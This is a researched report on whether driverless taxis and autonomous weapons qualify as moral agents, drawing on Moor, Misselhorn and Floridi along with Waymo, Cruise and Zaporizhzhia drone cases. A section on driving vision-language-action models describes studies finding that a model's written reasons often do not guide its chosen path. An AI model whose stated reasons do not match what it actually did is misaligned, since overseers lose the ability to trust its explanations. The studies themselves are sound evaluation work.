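# Whether self-driving cars and autonomous weapons already count as moral agents

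## What a moral agent is, and why the definition decides the question

A moral agent is something that can do right or wrong. Moral judgment of its actions falls on the agent itself rather than on someone who made or used it. Adult human beings are the standard example. Machines entered the discussion when engineers began to build devices that act without a person steering each step. As of late 2026, driverless taxis carry passengers in American cities, and armies are testing autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Some philosophers hold that machines like these can already be moral agents. Others think no such machine could be one without a mind. Much of the disagreement arises because the two camps mean different things by the term.

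### Two kinds of machine that did harm

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo taxi with no safety operator aboard struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, according to the US road-safety regulator (NHTSA, 2026). Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports federal accident investigators' preliminary findings that the girl got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it, and that the taxi, traveling at 17 mph, braked and hit her near its front-right headlight. She had minor injuries. The investigating board is still investigating the cause (NTSB, 2026).

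An older crash is harder to judge because the car's own maneuver did some of the damage. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since closed. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) recounts that the taxi rolled 20 feet to the curb instead of stopping, with the pedestrian pinned beneath it.

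On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone approached a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two other people. Its operators had sent it to that gas station. Onboard software then chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks, according to Ukrainian officials and drone experts cited in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026).

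Neither "did wrong" nor "malfunctioned" describes the Santa Monica taxi very well, since on the findings so far it braked for a child who ran out in front of it. The Cruise car moved to the curb after a collision, which is often sensible but was terrible in that case. The drone did malfunction, in that it missed, but people object mainly to what it targeted. Its makers had apparently trained it to find propane tanks, and it went for propane tanks in a city. If the drone did wrong at all, it did so partly through its target recognition, which worked.

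It may also be that only people did wrong here and the drone was their instrument. Two people Kramer interviewed describe the weapon in these competing ways. Col. Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defenses, told him that "machines are making decisions to strike." Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert in Kharkiv, called the same drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects." They may not disagree about anything the drone did.

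### Agent, moral agent, responsible party, moral patient

Writers on the subject often run four ideas together.

An *agent* is something that acts. Even a spider walking across a table qualifies, unlike a crumb rolling off it. At a minimum, an agent and its surroundings must affect each other, and most accounts also require some independence from outside control and some intelligence in reaching a goal. A *moral agent* is an agent whose actions people can judge right or wrong as its own. To have *responsibility* for an act is to be answerable for it, so that blame, praise or punishment would be fair. This takes more than causing something, since ice on a road causes crashes and nobody blames it. Responsibility also differs from legal liability, which a court can sometimes impose on a party that did nothing blameworthy. A *moral patient* is something that others can wrong, whether or not it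 can do wrong itself.

Five familiar cases help to keep these apart.

| | Agent? | Moral agent? | Responsible? | Moral patient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely, if at all | No | No | No |
| Dog | Yes | Most say no | No | Yes |
| Small child | Yes | In part | Hardly | Yes |
| Company | Yes, as a group | Disputed | In law, yes; morally, disputed | Most say no |
| Adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

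Some of these cells are contestable. A few philosophers and biologists credit dogs and other social animals with a kind of morality because of their empathy or the way they punish rule-breakers. Still, the middle rows show that the ideas are distinct. When a three-year-old hits her brother, her parents say that what she did was wrong, but they don't blame her as they would blame an adult. So we can judge an act wrong without blaming whoever did it.

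Courts fine companies and the public condemns them, although companies have no feelings. Dogs do have feelings, but courts don't fine them. So anyone who argues that a car can't be a moral agent because it can't suffer needs a further premise connecting suffering with the ability to do wrong. Such premises exist, but they need some defense.

### The standard account and the engineer's sense of "agent"

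On the standard account, a moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons. In a tradition that goes back to David Hume, philosophers commonly analyze a reason as a pair of mental states, a belief and a pro-attitude (a desire or other attitude in favor of bringing something about). For example, someone gives to a charity because she thinks it good to relieve suffering and believes that this charity will relieve it. To count as a moral agent, she must also be conscious, understand what makes her reason a moral one, and be free to act on it or not. On this view, a moral agent is also morally responsible, and can fairly be blamed for not acting on a moral reason when it could have.

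Immanuel Kant judged the moral worth of an action by its motive. His prudent merchant charges honest prices because honesty is good for trade, so he acts in conformity with duty but not from duty. By that standard, good behavior alone, however reliable, doesn't make something a moral agent. The adult in the table meets the standard, the child is on her way to meeting it, and the taxi doesn't meet it, since nobody has shown that it understands why hitting a child is bad.

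The less demanding sense comes from software engineering, where engineers call a program an agent if it can run without a human operating it and can reason about the domain it works in. A chess program qualifies because it takes in the position, works out which moves are legal and selects one that serves the goal of winning. Misselhorn (2024), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, adds that its programmers could hardly be choosing the moves, since they play much worse than it does. Applied to ethics, this sense makes a moral agent a system of this sort whose behavior people can assess as good or bad. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders based a test on what such a system does, and John Sullins based one on how observers best explain what it does.

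This sense of "moral agent" excludes blame and rights by design. James Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, writes that robots that fall short of human moral agency would have no rights, and that people could hold them causally responsible for what they do and then repair them. Repair differs from how parents hold children responsible, and it would be odd to call repairing a car a punishment.

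Moor again uses chess to defend the looser sense. A chess computer can play without consciousness because it only needs to receive the relevant information and process it well enough to make good moves. He sees no reason why doing ethics should be different. The analogy is weaker than it looks, though, because the rules of chess determine what a good move is, regardless of the player's motive. Kant's example of the merchant is meant to show that motives do matter in ethics. A defender of the standard account can therefore accept everything Moor says about chess and deny that it applies to ethics.

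### Moor's four types

One can treat moral agency as a scale instead of choosing between the two senses. Moor distinguishes four types in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a 2009 article that restates a scheme he published in 2006.

*Ethical impact agents* have effects that matter ethically, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's examples include a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduced the need to exploit children as riders. *Implicit ethical agents* have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security, such as a cockpit alarm that warns pilots they are too close to the ground or a cash machine that checks the balance before paying out. Unethical behavior can also be built in, as when a virus configures a home computer to send spam. *Explicit ethical agents* identify and process ethical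 information in a variety of situations and can reasonably resolve conflicts between principles. Moor describes them as acting *from* ethics and not merely according to it. *Full ethical agents*, of which normal adults are the standard example, also make ethical judgments and have consciousness, free will and intentionality, which is the capacity for mental states that are about something.

Both machines are ethical impact agents, as the casualties show. Both are also implicit agents. The car is one because its software includes a safety consideration, braking for pedestrians. The drone looks more like the spam-sending computer, if the Ukrainian account of its training is right.

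Whether either machine is an explicit agent is open to dispute, as an incident in Austin, Texas, shows. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its stop arms out and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to Land Line's report on the investigators' findings. One could say that the car identified the ethically important fact and sought information about it before acting, which is a fair part of what Moor requires of an explicit agent. Or one could say that it was checking whether a traffic rule applied, a process that need not have involved the rule's purpose of protecting children.

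The traffic-rule reading seems closer to the evidence, but Moor's 2007 wording does not rule out the alternative. He requires only that an explicit agent "act as if it had" general principles, and he allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be one of degree.

The weapon design closest to an explicit agent comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, and Misselhorn discusses it at length. Arkin's ethics module would apply four principles from the laws of war: a weapon may attack only legitimate targets, only for some military advantage, with as little unnecessary suffering as possible, and by proportionate means. A weapon that really weighed these principles would have a better claim to moral agency than the taxi. The reports from Zaporizhzhia describe nothing like this. Ukrainian officials say the drone's computer contained terrain images for navigation and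 code specifying the types of target to attack.

Other critics object to the bottom of the scale. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that Moor's weaker ethical agents aren't agents at all. The argument is persuasive for the watch. A thermostat that keeps an elderly tenant from freezing is also an ethical impact agent, but calling it one means only that it has effects. The argument is less persuasive for a car that has to respond to traffic nobody scripted in advance.

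Moor's scale also measures two things at once, skill with ethical information and possession of a mind. The dog and the small child are conscious and have goals of their own, so they have much of what Moor reserves for the top type. But neither can apply general principles to new situations and resolve conflicts between those principles, the ability that defines the type below. Skill and mind seem to form successive steps only for machines. A machine might become very good at handling ethical information without having a mind.

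### Functional and full moral agency

Misselhorn draws this distinction more directly. A machine is a *functional* moral agent if it can recognize and process the morally relevant aspects of a situation as such and respond to them appropriately. *Full* moral agents are also conscious, have intentionality and can reflect critically on what they do, and so far, she says, only humans qualify. She places functional agents between Kant's merchant and the person who acts from duty, because moral considerations produce their behavior but they feel neither compassion nor guilt. They also aren't responsible for what they do, and she calls this agency without responsibility "the central mark of AI systems."

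The words "as such" require a system to process the moral aspects of a situation as moral. Misselhorn lists driving and war among the areas where machines face moral decisions, but a machine can face a situation that calls for a moral decision without making one. A self-driving taxi that classifies a child as an obstacle with a predicted path, and brakes, may do what a decent driver would do without processing any aspect of the scene as moral.

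She also holds that functional moral agency depends on people in a way that full moral agency doesn't. Her example is a chatbot that detects when a user is in a mental crisis and offers help, which she counts as a basic functional moral agent. If humanity died out and the chatbot kept running, she argues, it would no longer be a moral agent, because nobody would be left to interpret the pixels on its display or grant it that status. The last surviving human, in her view, would still be a full moral agent.

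This doesn't quite fit her own definition. If functional agency consists in processing information, and the chatbot still processes information, it is hard to see what it has lost. Her answer is presumably that a system's functions can be described in several ways, and that human purposes decide which description counts. But then "the taxi is a functional moral agent" is partly a statement about the people describing the taxi, and someone who wanted to know whether the wrong was the *taxi's own* may feel that their question hasn't been answered.

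### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Both machines are described as "autonomous", a word that causes more confusion than any other in the debate. Engineers use it to mean acting without a human directing each step (*operational autonomy*). Philosophers, following Kant, usually mean acting on aims and principles that are one's own (*self-government*). Misselhorn explicitly uses the engineering sense, giving the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that gets around the house unsupervised.

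The official definitions of autonomy describe what a machine does without human intervention, and meeting them doesn't imply that the machine has adopted any aim. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, the International Committee of the Red Cross considers a weapon autonomous if it selects a target and uses force against it without human intervention, and US military policy defines the term similarly. Waymo describes its driving system as Level 4 on an engineering scale, which means roughly that it drives within set conditions without a human ready to take over.

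Operational autonomy is also limited to particular steps. In the more common kind of AI-guided drone, a pilot designates the target and software handles the last seconds of flight. At Zaporizhzhia the software also chose the target, but people had fixed the place and the categories of things to hit. The Santa Monica taxi braked without instruction, and afterward a remote assistant directed it to the curb. A small child running around a playground has plenty of operational autonomy but, unlike an adult, not much self-government.

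The argument "The car is autonomous, autonomous beings are moral agents, so the car is a moral agent" uses "autonomous" in two senses. The first premise is true only in the engineer's sense of operating without human control, and the second is plausible only in the philosopher's sense of self-government. Skeptics can make the same mistake when they argue that a drone isn't a moral agent because programmers set its goals. That is a reason to deny that the drone governs itself, but it is a reason to deny moral agency only if moral agency requires self-government, and on less demanding accounts it doesn't.

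We can't say whether a machine is a moral agent without specifying the machine and the criteria for moral agency. The answer for a taxi that brakes for children may not apply to a drone that looks for propane tanks.

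## How a self-driving car and an autonomous weapon choose what to do

A driverless taxi plans its own path down a street, but a rider chooses the destination and a company decides how cautious the car should be. People and software also share the decisions in autonomous weapons. How they divide them varies a lot from one weapon to the next, and armies disclose much less about this than car companies do.

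### Levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed, but a human driver has to watch the road constantly. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions but may need the driver to take over. A Level 4 car, such as one of Waymo's taxis, doesn't need a human ready to drive as long as it stays within set limits, such as one part of a city in suitable weather. A Level 5 car would drive itself anywhere a person could drive, but nobody sells one.

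The levels describe who has to be ready to drive, so they measure only operational autonomy. A simple shuttle that follows one fixed route with nobody aboard could rank above a much more sophisticated car whose driver has to keep watching the road.

### From sensors to steering

Much of the public information about Waymo's software comes from two company posts, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Both are promotional, but they describe fairly specifically what the software does and in what order.

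The car senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar. Cameras pick up street signs and the colors of traffic lights, radar tracks speeds through rain or fog, and lidar uses laser pulses to measure distances and capture the shape of the scene. A neural network combines these inputs over time. Its output includes a list of objects with their properties, as well as embeddings, which are strings of numbers that can carry details engineers didn't think to label. The software treats the car's detailed map as one more input, which leaves more computing power for whatever is new on the street, such as a temporary stop sign.

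A second network uses all this to predict what other road users will do and to generate possible trajectories for the car, meaning paths with timings.

A slower system runs alongside these fast steps. With the help of Google's Gemini, Waymo trained a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to handle scenes that are rare or hard to interpret. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, the fast system might detect only the clear lane, but the slower model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. Waymo calls these signals "hints" and says that vision-language models are too slow to control a car in real time.

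Before the car acts, a separate safety system checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. It can block a path that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

The last step turns the path into movement. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a research driving model that plans 64 positions a tenth of a second apart, or a little over six seconds of driving. The model expresses the plan as an acceleration and a curvature for each interval, which correspond to the pedals and the steering wheel. In road tests, the model took 99 milliseconds to produce a plan, so a car can replace each plan long before completing it.

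### A cyclist on a narrow road

After generating possible paths and before steering, the software must choose one. A textbook method is to give each path a penalty score and pick the one with the lowest.

Take an invented example. A car comes up behind a cyclist. Waiting behind her costs 8 seconds and carries a collision risk of 1 in 1,000,000. Passing her costs 1 second, at a risk of 1 in 100,000. The software scores both options with this formula:

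cost = seconds lost + S × probability of a collision

Engineers choose S, which states how many seconds of delay they would accept to prevent one collision.

| Value of S | Cost of waiting | Cost of passing | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 8 + 1 = 9 | 1 + 10 = 11 | Waits |
| 500,000 | 8 + 0.5 = 8.5 | 1 + 5 = 6 | Passes |

Waiting and passing score equally when S is about 778,000, or roughly nine days of delay per collision. The car waits if S is higher and passes if it is lower.

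The car detected the cyclist, estimated both risks and compared the costs, and no engineer decided that it should wait behind her in particular. Given those estimates, though, its choice depends on S, which people set. If the road were wider and the risk of passing fell to 5 in 1,000,000, the cost of passing at the higher value of S would drop from 11 to 6, and the car would pass. So two cars can behave differently either because they are in different places or because their makers set S differently.

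Real systems weigh more than two things, and the decision about how much each one counts may be hidden in an ordinary engineering choice. In *Autonomy*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler describes such a choice by Uber's engineers. They worried that automatic emergency braking would respond to false alarms, such as a pedestrian standing harmlessly on the sidewalk, and make their test cars behave erratically. So the cars, including the one that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, had no automatic emergency braking in self-driving mode.

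### What learned driving changes

Older self-driving systems had separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, and engineers designed the formats in which each module passed its results to the next. In an end-to-end system, developers jointly train neural networks to turn raw sensor data into the car's motion. *Alpamayo-R1* says this approach lets developers improve the whole system at once and train it on far more data, but that such systems remain fragile in rare, dangerous situations, which seldom appear in the training data.

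Waymo's design falls between the two. The company trains its components together but keeps the explicit list of objects, partly to give the safety check something definite to work with. Waymo warns that a pure end-to-end system risks failures that nobody can explain.

Learning also makes the S in the cyclist example harder to find. Waymo's posts contain no such formula. The company says it trains its driving models to produce safe, comfortable and lawful sequences of actions, and that the software receives rewards and penalties in simulation. Someone still has to decide how heavily to penalize a near miss compared with a hard stop, but the resulting trade-off is spread across the network's internal settings and mixed with what the model learned from examples of driving. To find out what S amounts to, engineers might have to run the car behind many simulated cyclists and see when it passes.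 People shape the choice in both kinds of system, but in the learned kind they may be unable to state the value they have given S.

### Cars that write down their reasons

Some recent models, which developers call vision-language-action models, produce a written reason before they produce a path. NVIDIA trained one of them, *Alpamayo-R1*, on driving scenes labeled with the causes of each decision, then trained it further by rewarding agreement between its written reasons and its actions. The company reports that its planning was up to 12% more accurate on difficult cases than that of a version that output only a path.

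A typical line of such reasoning is "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side." This looks like a step toward moral agency on the standard account, in which an agent acts for reasons. If a car slows because its software detected a pedestrian entering the crosswalk, and the text reports that cause, the text is evidence of why the car slowed. But a model can also produce a sensible reason that played no part in the maneuver. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of this research, points out that in some designs the text and the path both come from the same visual features, and the path doesn't depend on the text.

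Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning guides its driving by changing the text and checking whether the path changes. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in a simulator for *VLADriveBench*, a study from Uber's self-driving research group. On an empty street, they replaced the reasoning of a later NVIDIA model, Alpamayo 1.5, with a false report of a car ahead. After about six seconds, the vehicle had traveled 20 meters less than in an undisturbed run. ORION, a model from another team, also slowed down when given text from a moment when it had braked, but the same words in random order worked just as well, and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect. Yet ORION's written reasons matched its actions more closely than Alpamayo's did, so agreement between reasons and actions was a poor guide to whether the reasoning guided the driving.

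In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including both of these, and found only a weak link between the reasoning a model writes and the path it chooses. They reversed or swapped the decision in the text, then subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording, since any change in wording can slightly change a model's output. Changing the meaning shifted the path only slightly compared with blanking out the cameras.

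The seemingly conflicting results for Alpamayo 1.5 may be compatible. Nguyen and colleagues used simulated images unlike the real ones NVIDIA had trained the model on, which they say probably weakened its vision and exaggerated the influence of the text. Manalu and colleagues made a demanding comparison, measuring the text's influence against the effect of removing vision entirely. The text may affect the car's driving more when the images are less clear or informative. Either way, a written reason isn't enough to show that the car acted for that reason.

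Today's self-driving taxis don't compose sentences at every junction. According to *AutoE2E* (2026), which presents a driving model with no language component, NVIDIA intends Alpamayo mainly as a teacher for smaller models, because research models tend to need more computing power than a car can carry. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends asking whether a system uses language in training, while planning a maneuver, or to explain the maneuver afterward. Only language that the system uses while planning could be among the car's reasons for the maneuver.

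### Learning between drives, and help from a distance

Waymo determines most of how its cars drive before a trip begins. It trains the networks, sets the limits that the safety check enforces and draws the boundaries of the service area. During the trip, the car computes where things are, what they will probably do and which path to take.

The networks are trained outside the car. Waymo (2026) says that its software practices over billions of simulated miles. By its account, the company also automatically reviews real trips, flags poor driving, generates better alternatives and retrains the models on them. Waymo says it then uses large "teacher" models to train smaller ones that fit in a car, and releases a new version only after it passes a safety review.

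Waymo suspended its San Antonio service earlier in 2026, citing concerns about how its cars performed in flooding, and updated the software so that they could detect floodwater. The taxis returned in September, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026). A human driver who has trouble in a flooded underpass will be warier the next day. On Waymo's account, the same experience changes how a taxi drives only through a software update, which also changes cars that have never been near the underpass. Whether this counts as the *car* adapting depends on whether the agent is taken to be a single vehicle or the whole system that produces its software.

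Remote staff can give a car information or tell it where to go while it is on the road, and their mistakes can become the car's, as the Austin school-bus case showed. But they have little influence over what the car does in the second after a child steps out; in Santa Monica, help came only after the taxi had braked.

Wheeler holds that a vehicle isn't autonomous in any reasonable sense if it must consult a human, on board or remote, before it categorizes or acts. By his standard, the car in Austin stopped being autonomous when it queried a human about the bus, but the car in Santa Monica was autonomous when it braked.

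### What counts as an autonomous weapon

This report has so far followed the US Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon, which is one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." The department also includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as long as they can attack without the operator's input.

Lundgren and Wood call this the standard view in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026, draft dated November 3) and note that the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch share its main idea. They also show that it covers missile interceptors and missiles that home in on radar transmitters, both of which have existed for decades. It even covers landmines, because once someone arms a mine, it attacks whoever steps on it with no further human decision. A weapon can evidently be autonomous in this sense without being intelligent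 or even containing a computer.

Lundgren and Wood think the standard view is too broad. Read literally, it covers combat dogs and perhaps soldiers, who also select and engage targets. It also leaves out a temporarily broken weapon, which can't select anything. In 2026, a UN expert group agreed on a definition that covers weapons capable of attacking in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood argue that this criterion doesn't narrow the definition much, because debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people.

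Other definitions are stricter. Britain's defense ministry once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which made it easy to say that Britain had no autonomous weapons. The ministry has since softened that wording. In 2022, the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed defining an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, and that may also be able to change the rules by which it changes them.

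Lundgren and Wood object that the word "agent" makes the definition too strict. They say agency implies being able to take responsibility for genuine choices, which no existing machine can do. On their reading, the definition would exclude every weapon that anyone currently worries about.

The objection works only if an "agent" must be able to answer for its actions. Taddeo and Blanchard spell out what they mean by the word, and the changes of internal state they describe happen in any computer with a memory. A missile interceptor is an agent in the engineer's sense, and nobody thinks of blaming it. Lundgren and Wood have a better case against weapons that rewrite their own rules in the field. They argue that such a weapon would be illegal to use because nobody could test in advance how it would behave. Taddeo and Blanchard, however, list the ability to rewrite rules as optional.

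Lundgren and Wood's starting definition covers machine-based weapons that, when working properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. They would then specify which functions are autonomous, because software that tracks a target a person has already identified raises fewer concerns than software that finds the target itself. This is a sensible way to describe weapons. But they also say it should be settled that machines only "execute processes" and never make decisions in a philosophically relevant sense. People who credit machines with moral agency dispute this claim, and the definition works just as well without it.

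### Defensive guns, loitering munitions and drones that lose their link

Navies have long mounted automatic guns, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, on ships to shoot down incoming missiles, which can arrive too fast for a sailor to aim at them. Once the crew switches the gun to automatic mode, it detects, tracks and fires at objects that match the kind of threat it was built for. The crew can switch it off again. The gun selects its targets, but only from a narrow range, and only after someone has judged that anything approaching in that way is probably an attack.

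A loitering munition is a flying bomb that circles over an area until it has a target. For many models, an operator watches the video and picks the target, so they aren't autonomous weapons under the US definition. Others find their own targets. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, searches for radar transmitters and dives at them. Its users decide where to send it and what kinds of radar it looks for, but they don't necessarily know which transmitter it will strike.

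Some drones can finish an attack after losing their radio link. A pilot chooses a target, such as a vehicle, and flies the drone toward it. If jamming then cuts the connection, the onboard software keeps the drone on course for the last stretch. The US definition of an autonomous weapon excludes this drone because a person selected the target, even though nobody can call it back once the link is lost. The definition includes the ship's gun, although its crew can stop it at any moment. Public debate often confuses the question of whether a machine picks the target with the separate question of whether anyone can stop it.

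### Documented and alleged attacks

Landmines and automatic defensive weapons have certainly struck individual targets that no human chose. It is much less certain how often more mobile weapons have searched for people or vehicles and attacked them without a human decision.

The usual example comes from Libya in 2020. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used drones and other weapons against retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The weapons it named included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made attack drone, which it classed as a lethal autonomous weapon. The panel said that such systems could attack without a data link to an operator. It gave no confirmed case of a Kargu-2 finding and killing a person on its own, although some news reports presented this as the first time an autonomous drone had killed someone. The manufacturer,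 STM, has said that the drone attacks only when an operator orders it to.

The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is more specific, because it concerns what the onboard software did in one attack, but it comes from one side of the war. Even if the Ukrainian account is right, whether the software "selected" the target depends on whether the target was the gas station or the propane tanks. In that account, people selected the gas station and the software apparently selected the tanks. The US definition doesn't settle which of the two counts as the target.

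Better reporting may not resolve many such cases. A drone can fly the same path and hit the same truck with or without a human operator, and the army that launched it may have reasons to exaggerate or conceal how much the software did.

### How many are in use

Waymo says it operates in 15 US metropolitan areas and completes more than 500,000 paid rides a week (UA.News, *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*). It was providing about 50,000 a week in May 2024, and Tesla, Zoox and Motional are expanding too (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). Denver, San Diego and Tampa joined Waymo's public service in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

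Waymo doesn't publish the size of its fleet in each city. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. With the smaller cities, the estimates total at least 3,600.

There are no comparable public totals for autonomous weapons, and any count would depend heavily on the definition. The US definition includes ships' guns and interceptors that have been in service for decades, but excludes many of the AI-guided drones in Ukraine because a pilot still designates the target. Weapons like the one at Zaporizhzhia seem to be a small part of the total whether or not those drones are counted, though they attract most of the attention.

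### Who decides what

| Machine | Who sets the aim | Who or what picks the means | What is learned | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | The rider picks the destination; the company sets the balance of speed, comfort and risk | The car's software, sometimes with advice from remote staff | Perception, prediction and path planning, between updates | The rider, remote staff or the company |
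| Ship's defensive gun | The navy and the crew | The gun's software, which picks the incoming object and fires | Usually nothing; it follows preset rules | The crew |
| Radar-seeking loitering munition | The users, who choose the area and the kinds of radar | The munition, which finds a transmitter and dives at it | Usually nothing; it looks for known signals | Often nobody after launch |
| Drone that has lost its link | The pilot, who chose the target | The onboard software, for the last stretch | Following a target in images, before the flight | Nobody, unless the link returns |
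| Zaporizhzhia drone, on the Ukrainian account | The operators, who chose the gas station, and the makers, who chose the types of target | The onboard software, which chose the exact target | Recognizing types of target, before the flight | Not publicly known |

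## A test based on what the system does: interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, proposed a test for moral agency that a system passes if it changes in certain ways and its actions can cause good or harm. The test does not depend on who set the system's aims or whether it has a mind. Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, restates the test and answers objections to it.

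### States, rules and levels of abstraction

The test describes a system by its *states*, the conditions it can be in, and its *transition rules*, which determine how it gets from one state to another. An ordinary traffic light has the states red, green and yellow, and its rule may be to move to the next color after 30 seconds.

A system must meet three conditions to count as an agent. It is *interactive* if it and its surroundings can act on each other, as when a traffic light turns green because a car has rolled over a sensor. It is *autonomous* if it can change state without a stimulus, as a light on a timer does. This is a much weaker condition than operational autonomy or self-government, and even a pendulum meets it. A system is *adaptable* if its interactions can change its transition rules, the rules by which it changes state. A traffic light would be adaptable if it learned from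 passing cars when rush hour comes and lengthened its green phase then.

Whether a system meets the conditions depends on the *level of abstraction*, the set of features that an observer chooses to consider. Floridi thinks many definitions rest on such a choice without anyone noticing. For example, a tomato is a berry to a botanist and a vegetable to a cook. To test whether a machine could be intelligent, Alan Turing first limited what the judge could observe to a typed conversation, then specified what would count as success.

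Floridi illustrates the conditions with things that a video camera might record for 30 seconds:

| | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | No |
| Pendulum | No | Yes | No |
| Solar system | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mailbox or mill | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes |
| Juggernaut (a huge, unstoppable vehicle) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alice, a human being | Yes | Yes | Yes |

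Only Alice is an agent. But 30 seconds is too short to watch most people learn anything, so her "yes" for adaptability seems to depend on viewers already knowing that people learn. Floridi chose the camera partly to exclude such knowledge.

### A machine made of matchboxes

The choice of level matters most for adaptability, as Floridi shows with Menace, a device that Donald Michie described in 1961. Menace plays tic-tac-toe with 304 matchboxes, one for each position it may face. The beads in each box stand for possible moves, and a person draws one at random to choose Menace's move. After a loss, the person removes the beads for the moves Menace made. After a draw, the person replaces each of those beads with two of the same kind, and after a win, with four. Bad moves become rarer until Menace stops losing.

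Someone who watches a single game finds Menace interactive and autonomous but can't see it learn. Over a long series of games, its play visibly improves, so at that level it is adaptable and therefore an agent. But someone who opens the boxes and reads the instructions sees that the rule was always to draw a bead at random from the box for the current position. Only the beads changed, and they are part of Menace's state. At this level Menace isn't adaptable, so it isn't an agent.

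Floridi reaches similar verdicts about a spam filter that learns its user's preferences and a paint whose electrical properties change when the structure under it vibrates. Each is an agent to an observer who sees only its inputs and outputs, but not to one who knows how it works. A company can be an agent too, because it can change its own strategies for making decisions.

Elsewhere in the chapter he says that if a system visibly stores its rules among its states, adaptability may follow from the other two conditions. That is hard to reconcile with his verdict on the open matchboxes.

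### From agent to moral agent

In Floridi's account, an agent is a *moral* agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. He takes the unusual view that evil is the destruction or impoverishment of anything that exists, but the test works just as well with ordinary ideas of harm.

Floridi's main argument uses a story about two agents, H and W, who look after hospital patients. Both record a patient's condition, adjust the room's temperature and revise their procedures after successes and failures. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human and the other is a program, but an observer at this level can't tell which is which. Floridi concludes that if the human is a moral agent, the program must be one too.

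This follows only if the chosen level includes everything that makes the human a moral agent. A defender of the standard account would say it leaves out the most important part, the human's understanding of what killing a patient means. The story shows only that the two are alike in the features Floridi selected.

### The taxi and the weapons

The table below applies the conditions to each machine during a single operation, as seen by someone who knows how it works.

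| Machine | Interactive | Autonomous, in Floridi and Sanders's sense | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | Yes; it brakes for people, and they react to it | Yes; it can carry on through a plan with nothing new happening | No |
| Landmine | Yes, once | No, unless a timer can disarm it | No |
| Ship's defensive gun | Yes | Yes, if scanning for targets counts as a change of state | No |
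| Radar-seeking loitering munition | Yes | Yes; it flies a search pattern before any radar appears | No |
| Drone that has lost its link | Yes | Barely; it mostly responds to the image of its target | No |
| Zaporizhzhia drone, on the Ukrainian account | Yes | Yes; it followed a route | Nothing reported suggests so |

Every machine here fails the adaptability criterion. Floridi's examples of adaptable systems, which he takes from a 1997 textbook, include "autonomous vehicles that learn to drive on public roads." Waymo's taxis have learned to drive, but they don't learn during a trip. A taxi that finds a lane blocked can take account of the blockage, which changes its state, but its rules for dealing with blocked lanes don't change until the next software update.

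The verdict changes if the observer can't see the software and watches for longer. Someone in San Antonio who compared Waymo's taxis before and after this year's suspension could find that their response to floodwater had changed. At this level, which is like watching a series of games, the taxis look adaptable. An engineer at Waymo would see that the company had replaced the software with a new version.

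The taxi fails the adaptability condition because its changes depend on the judgment of Waymo's staff, who work out what went wrong, decide what to train and approve the release. People also move Menace's beads, but they do so by following a manual. The system that changes its own rules as a result of its own experience is the whole fleet together with its engineers and their computers. Floridi can accept that, since he counts organizations as agents. But then the moral agent his test picks out is something like a company, and the taxi that hit the child in Santa Monica is one of its parts.

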